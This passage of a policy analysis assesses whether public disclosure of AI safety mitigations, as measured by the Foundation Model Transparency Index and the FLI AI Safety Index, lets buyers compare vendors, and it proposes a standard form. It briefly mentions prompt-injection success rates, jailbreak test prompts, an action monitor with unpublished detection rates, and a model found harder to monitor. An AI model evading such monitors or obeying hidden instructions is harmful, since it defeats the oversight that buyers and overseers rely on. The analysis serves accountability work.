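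Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends the law's basic design. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The evidence can then inform stricter rules later, which is safer than fixing rules now that may soon be wrong. The report treats the level of detail in frameworks as a choice that California still has to make as it implements the law, so vagueness may be partly curable without a new statute. It also recommends that California strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. (Contributors have since moved to Anthropic, to OpenAI and to the California office that receives the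 incident reports, as the report discloses.)

SB 53 does more to help California trust vendors' statements than to help it verify them. The law gives the state documents, incident reports, whistleblower protections and the power to sue, but no right to inspect a vendor's systems and no routine audit. The attorney general can subpoena records once he suspects a problem, as he did with OpenAI. If a mitigation is off on one product without the vendor saying so, and has caused no incident, he would first need a reason to suspect it, most likely from an employee who knows.

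## Is openness about mitigations a sound basis for comparing vendors?

A buyer can't subpoena a vendor's records, but it can compare what vendors publish and choose the most open one. This shortcut is appealing because outsiders can easily see how open a vendor is, but not how good most of its mitigations are. Two published indices already rank AI companies in ways that seem to help with this comparison.

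### What the two indices measure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about their foundation models, which are general-purpose models that people build other products on. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their flagship models. A company gets a point for answering a question in enough detail, whatever the answer is. For example, it can earn a point for publishing a test of its mitigations even if the results were poor.

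The average score was 40.7, down from 58 in 2024. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney got 14. Among the largest frontier vendors, Anthropic got 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. (One passage of the paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but the published average fits only the 46 and 31 given elsewhere.)

The fall from 58 probably exaggerates the change. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), this was the first edition to change the questions. The team kept only nine of the 100 unchanged and made several others harder. It also scored four companies for the first time, and two of them tied for last place. But some vendors did disclose less than before. In 2024 OpenAI explained how its reviewers and automated systems detect misuse, and how it warns, suspends or bans users. The system card for o3, the model the index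 covered in 2025, had much less about enforcement.

Ten of the 100 questions concern mitigations directly. Five are about mitigations for the model itself:

- Eight of the 13 companies list the mitigations they added after the model's main training.
- Five explain which risk each mitigation addresses.
- Three (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) publish results on how well the mitigations work.
- None publishes the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat those tests.
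- Eight describe how they protect the model from theft.

Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tie for the top score here, four out of five. The other five questions cover mitigations in the company's products, mitigations for outside developers and enterprises, guidance on responsible use, and ways to detect AI-generated content. Seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, got full marks on these, so the questions hardly help a buyer choose among the big vendors.

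IBM and Anthropic have identical scores on both groups of questions, so IBM's 49-point lead in the total score comes entirely from other subjects. At least 31 of those points come from questions about what went into building the model, such as training data and computing power. A buyer comparing mitigations should look at these ten questions and ignore the total.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to judge safety practice. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators and graded nine companies in six domains. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. (One sentence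 of the report gives OpenAI a C+, but the tables give a C, as does Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).)

The domain grades are more useful to a buyer than the overall grade, but they still combine several measures. Information Sharing covers whether a company publishes its system prompts, whether it answered the institute's own survey, and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. Current Harms combines safety benchmarks with privacy, the handling of serious incidents, and military work. A hospital might care about only some of these.

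The experts worked mainly from public documents, plus survey answers from five of the nine companies. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also finds it hard to distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. So the grades are expert judgements of practice, based largely on disclosures. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that they don't certify how safely individual models perform in production. The evidence stops at 3 June, before the Hugging Face attack and the release of Astra.

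The table shows the eight companies that appear in both indices. The last three columns are grades from the Future of Life Institute.

| Company | Transparency index, total | Transparency index, model mitigations | Information Sharing | Current Harms | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 80% | B+ | B- | C+ |
| Google | 41 | 40% | B- | C | C |
| OpenAI | 35 | 80% | B- | C | C |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 20% | D- | D- | F |
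| Meta | 31 | 0% | D+ | D- | D+ |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0% | D | C- | D- |
| Mistral | 18 | 20% | D- | F | F |
| xAI | 14 | 0% | D | F | F |

### The argument for choosing the most open vendor

A buyer who treats openness as a sign of good mitigations is relying on three premises:

1. Careful vendors disclose more than careless ones.
2. The mitigations a vendor discloses are the ones it runs for the customer.
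3. Different vendors' disclosures are comparable.

Economists have a good argument for the first premise. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that sellers will reveal the quality of their products even when no law requires it, as long as buyers can verify what they reveal.

Suppose three vendors' mitigations score 90, 60 and 30 for quality on an agreed scale. Each vendor knows its own score. The buyer knows the three scores but not which vendor has which, and will pay more for higher expected quality.

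1. If nobody discloses anything, the buyer expects 60 from each vendor, the average of the three. The vendor with 90 can do better by proving its score, so it does.
2. The buyer now knows that a silent vendor has either 60 or 30, and expects 45. The vendor with 60 can do better by proving its score, so it discloses too.
3. Only the vendor with 30 is left. The buyer reads its silence as a 30, so it gains nothing by staying quiet.

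The buyer ends up knowing everything. Openness is an excellent guide to quality in this situation, because only the worst vendor has no reason to disclose.

The result depends on the buyer being able to check the scores. Otherwise, all three vendors can claim 90, and the buyer still expects 60 from each, as if nobody had disclosed anything. The vendor whose score really is 90 loses the most because it can't distinguish itself from the other two.

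Penalties for lying can partly replace verification, but they have to be large when detection is unlikely. If buyers believed every claim, the vendor with 30 points would gain 60 by claiming 90. With a 5% chance of getting caught, lying is worthwhile unless the penalty exceeds 1,200 points, 20 times the gain. The $1 million maximum fine under California's law probably wouldn't deter a large vendor on its own, though the damage to its reputation might.

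Some vendors can also stay silent because disclosure has drawbacks, even if buyers can verify everything. Suppose auditors' fees and the release of details that help attackers together take the equivalent of 20 points from any vendor that proves its score. The vendor with 90 still discloses, because the 70 it has left is more than it would get by staying silent. The vendor with 60 would have only 40 left, which is less than the 45 that buyers expect from a silent vendor. It therefore stays silent, as does the vendor with 30, and buyers can no longer assume that a silent vendor is the worst one.

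### Do careful vendors disclose more?

The transparency index looks more like this last case than like full disclosure. Companies would presumably answer more than 41 of the 100 questions if buyers treated every unanswered one as bad news.

Companies seem to disclose more when their customers have a use for the information. The four that sell mainly to other businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68 points. The seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that Wan and colleagues class as consumer companies averaged about 23. Wan and colleagues note that a business that builds on a model takes on some of its risks, so it has a reason to ask questions. This fits the theory fairly well, but the pattern rests on only four companies, and IBM's business isn't much like OpenAI's. IBM estimates that the Granite model for which it scored 95 points cost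 about $10 million to build. A small model can do less damage, so its developer has less to mitigate and takes less risk in describing its mitigations.

The largest vendors are close together in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a very high one. If so, the companies' scores reflect what rank they consider acceptable more than how careful they are.

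The scores also reflect how willing a company is to do the reporting, and that work does not make its filters any harder to break. Seven companies prepared their own reports for the index and averaged about twice as many points as the other six, whose reports the researchers prepared from public material. The gap was much smaller (4.6 points against 3.5) on six questions that a company can satisfy only by having published something already. After the first round of scoring, companies gained nearly ten points on average by clarifying, correcting or adding to their answers.

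Buyers would most like to know whether companies that disclose more also have mitigations that hold up better under attack, but neither index tests this. To test it directly, researchers could give the same attackers equal time with each vendor's product and compare the results with the disclosure scores.

The Future of Life Institute's grades allow a rough check. When the letters are converted into the institute's grade points, Information Sharing and Current Harms have a correlation of about 0.8 across the nine companies, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. But most of this comes from the gap between the top three companies and everyone else. Among the other six, the correlation is about 0.3, which could easily be chance with so few companies. The two grades also aren't independent, because the same panel gave both. Current Harms also covers a good deal besides resistance to attack.

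xAI is a useful counterexample. It tied for last place in the transparency index and got no points for model mitigations. Yet its Grok 4.20 had the best balance in RefusalBench between refusing harmful biology requests and answering benign ones. The index scored an older model, Grok 3, so xAI may have improved in between. Another xAI model, Grok 4.3, did badly in the test of how chatbots respond to people in crisis. A vendor's mitigations can be good for one risk and poor for another, and no single openness score can capture that.

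The first premise is plausible as a weak tendency. A vendor that publishes nothing about its mitigations probably deserves some suspicion, especially if its competitors publish a lot. But among vendors that publish long documents, a buyer can learn very little from small differences in openness.

### Do the disclosures match the product, and each other?

The second premise often fails in small ways. OpenAI clearly describes its monitor for unwanted actions but doesn't provide it to developers who use its Chat Completions API. OpenAI would still get credit for the description in both indices. The transparency index includes one question about what customers receive, which is whether a company discloses the quantization of the model it serves through its five main channels. It has no question about whether each classifier is on in each of those channels.

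The index is also out of date, since it scored Anthropic on Claude 4, OpenAI on o3 and Google on Gemini 2.5. A company now choosing between Opus 5.5, Astra and Argon can use it to see how these vendors tend to behave, but not what they disclose about those models.

Comparability is the weakest of the three premises. Each company chose its own attacks, and the one that worked harder to find difficult attacks would get the worse score. Hidden instructions worked on Argon 0.7% of the time in Google's tests and on Astra 0.21% of the time in OpenAI's, but a buyer can't conclude from this that Astra is more than three times as good at resisting them. Scores for the same older model can differ between OpenAI's own cards, so comparing two vendors' cards is even riskier.

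Counting the entries on each vendor's list isn't a much better way to compare vendors. Wan and colleagues found that developers often describe their risks and mitigations differently. A misuse filter with three parts, like OpenAI's, could be one entry on one vendor's list and three on another's.

Vendors also have a commercial reason to exaggerate small differences. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute raised the problem of "safety-washing", in which companies promote a product as safer than its rivals even though they differ only marginally on the largest risks. A ranking by openness can make this worse because it always puts one vendor first, however small the differences are.

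### Objections and replies

Comparing vendors by what they publish can penalize those that disclose problems. OpenAI disclosed that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, but a competitor that never tested for this would have no such finding to report. The transparency index suggests that companies respond to this incentive. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of what their models can do, but only four evaluated the risks before release and published the results with the model. Wan and colleagues think this is because capability results help sell a product, while risk results could invite lawsuits.

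A buyer can avoid most of this problem by treating a missing result as unknown instead of as zero. Suppose one vendor reports that its monitor misses 10% of harmful actions, and another publishes no figure. If the buyer believes monitors of this kind miss 5% to 40%, the reported figure is near the low end of that range and should count in the first vendor's favour. The institute's reviewers seem to have reasoned this way about Alibaba, which they credited for disclosing its models' tendency to misbehave. But disclosing a weakness doesn't remove it, so Astra is still harder to monitor, and a customer who plans to run it unattended should take that seriously.

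Vendors sometimes have good reason to keep details of their mitigations secret. The transparency index counts a mitigation test as reproducible only if the company releases its code and prompts, and the prompts in a jailbreak test are working attacks, or at least useful templates for new ones. Understandably, no company got this point, and that isn't a good reason to think less of any of them. The argument for secrecy is weaker for general descriptions. Anthropic and Google both cite security as a reason to withhold other information, but both described their measures against model theft well enough to earn a point. Wan and colleagues think a company can describe such measures with little or no loss of security.

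If some details really are too dangerous to publish, a vendor can show an outside evaluator everything in confidence and let the evaluator publish a verdict. A buyer can reasonably count that verdict as evidence, but only as far as the buyer trusts the evaluator.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises the more basic objection that there is often nothing precise enough to verify. Ajeya Cotra worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but she writes in a personal capacity. She discusses the risk of losing control of AI systems, and argues that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about it that someone could cleanly confirm or disprove. She adds that no company's public claims cover all of the important questions. She thinks the most urgent need is for companies and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence and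 publish as much of it as they can.

Publication would also help people decide whether to trust evaluators. Other scientists can't judge an evaluator's work from its verdict alone. They need its evidence and methods to tell whether it was careless or too friendly to the company. METR's report on the attack included an appendix on its methods but not the prompts or code METR had used.

Cotra's objection is strongest for mitigations against the model's own behaviour. OpenAI doesn't publish a detection rate for its action monitor, so it is hard to think of a test result that would contradict the description. The objection is weaker for mitigations against misuse. Somebody with access to the prompts could disprove the claim that "Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of jailbreak prompts". When reading a list, a buyer can ask what result would prove each entry wrong, and entries for which there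 is no such result shouldn't count for much.

### An invented comparison

In this hypothetical example, a hospital is choosing between two vendors of a chat assistant for its laboratory staff. Vendor A lists 20 mitigations and vendor B lists eight. Outside evaluators have published evidence on two of A's mitigations and five of B's.

The hospital gives each entry 1 point if outside evidence supports it, 0.3 if there are only the vendor's own test results, and 0.1 if there is only a description. It then repeats the calculation using only the entries that matter for its laboratory, such as the biology filter, the rate of wrong refusals and the protection of patient data. The last row gives the score for a software company that runs coding agents and needs all the other entries.

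| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Entries on the list | 20 | 8 |
| Outside evidence / own results / description only | 2 / 6 / 12 | 5 / 1 / 2 |
| Score for all entries | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Entries relevant to the hospital | 1 / 2 / 3 | 4 / 1 / 1 |
| Score for the hospital | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| Entries relevant to the software company | 1 / 4 / 9 | 1 / 0 / 1 |
| Score for the software company | 3.1 | 1.1 |

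A is well ahead on the number of entries. Weighting the entries by evidence puts B slightly ahead, but A would lead again if the hospital trusted vendors' own tests a little more and gave each one more than 0.4 points.

Relevance to the buyer makes a bigger difference. Each vendor has six entries that matter to the hospital, and B has outside evidence for four of them, while A has it for only one. When only these entries count, B ranks higher unless the hospital trusts the vendors' own results more than outside evidence. The software company should choose A. Two reasonable buyers would therefore rank the vendors in opposite orders using the same lists, so no general index could have given both of them the right answer.

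The hospital should still be careful with its 4.4 against 1.9, for several reasons:

- Outside evidence can be bad news. If an evaluator found that B's biology filter stops only 60% of dangerous requests, B would still get the full point. The hospital could give it 0.6 instead, but to be fair it would need the same test for A.
- A low score means that a mitigation is unproven, and A's untested filter could be better than B's tested one.
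- Adding up points lets several minor entries make up for a missing essential one. The hospital could avoid this by setting minimum requirements first, such as evidence that the biology filter covers the cloud reseller it plans to use.
- Entries can overlap. Two filters that catch the same requests earn twice the points of one and provide little extra protection.

The score also does not show that any of these mitigations is turned on for the hospital's account. The hospital would need a contract or a test of its own service to establish that.

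### Towards lists that buyers can compare

Much of the work in this example would be unnecessary if vendors published their lists in a common format, and there is some evidence that they would use one. In 2025 the transparency index gave companies example answers for the first time, and the companies' disclosures became more alike. IBM copied the format of the examples in nearly all of its answers. Vendors' documents may therefore differ partly because nobody gave them a template.

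Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies, civil-society groups and academic institutions, has worked on documentation in several projects. *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency* (Howell and Ifayemi, 2024) compares the documentation requirements of eight policy frameworks to see how well they fit together. Vendors that must satisfy several governments have their own reasons to want a single format. A newer review covers what 13 model providers publish about their models' impact after release, including incidents and policy violations. It drew on more than 150 documents, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). Account bans and offline monitoring operate after release and are the mitigations buyers can least easily test, so a shared format for reporting on this stage would help buyers assess them.

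Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft from July, is instead meant to help companies decide what to include about AI in their financial and sustainability reports, mainly for investors. Its four parts cover governance, strategy, the management of risks and impacts, and metrics and targets. Companies would explain, for example, who audits their AI systems and how often, how they track whether their risk management works, and how their contracts divide liability with customers.

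Two ideas in the draft would suit lists of mitigations well: that formal reports should be comparable and verifiable, and that a company should disclose whatever could reasonably change a reader's decision and leave out the rest, a rule called materiality. Partnership on AI warns that long disclosures can hide the important facts, which is a fair criticism of a 217-page safety report. For a hospital, a biology filter missing from one reseller is material, while a general commitment to responsible AI is not.

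As they stand, though, the recommendations wouldn't let a customer compare two vendors' mitigations. They apply to whole companies, so a vendor could follow all of them without saying which products have a given classifier. Each company also decides what is material and which metrics to use. Partnership on AI isn't trying to create a new standard, and it doesn't require companies to follow its four-part structure.

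A format for buyers would have to describe one mitigation at a time. The table below shows what an entry might look like, based on OpenAI's published information about Astra's monitor for unwanted actions.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Mitigation | Monitor that reads the model's actions and reasoning |
| Where it runs | ChatGPT, Codex and the Responses API |
| Where it doesn't run | Chat Completions API |
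| Cloud resellers | Unclear |
| What happens when it triggers | A pause for review in some products; the task stops in others; only an alert for some stateless requests |
| Detection rate | Not published |
| False-alarm rate | Not published |
| Date of last change | Not published |

Filling in this form took information from several documents, but a buyer could read it in a minute. It gives an attacker no more help than OpenAI's own card does. If Anthropic and Google completed the same form, a buyer could see which of them covers cloud resellers and which measures detection. The rates would be comparable only if the vendors also used the same test, ideally one that an outside evaluator keeps private.

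The empty fields on a standard form may be its most useful part. In the example with three vendors, a vendor is worse off for staying silent only because the buyer knows exactly what it has failed to disclose. Most readers won't notice that a detection rate is missing from a long system card, but they would notice an empty field on a standard form. A vendor with a good detection rate would then have a reason to publish it before its competitors did.
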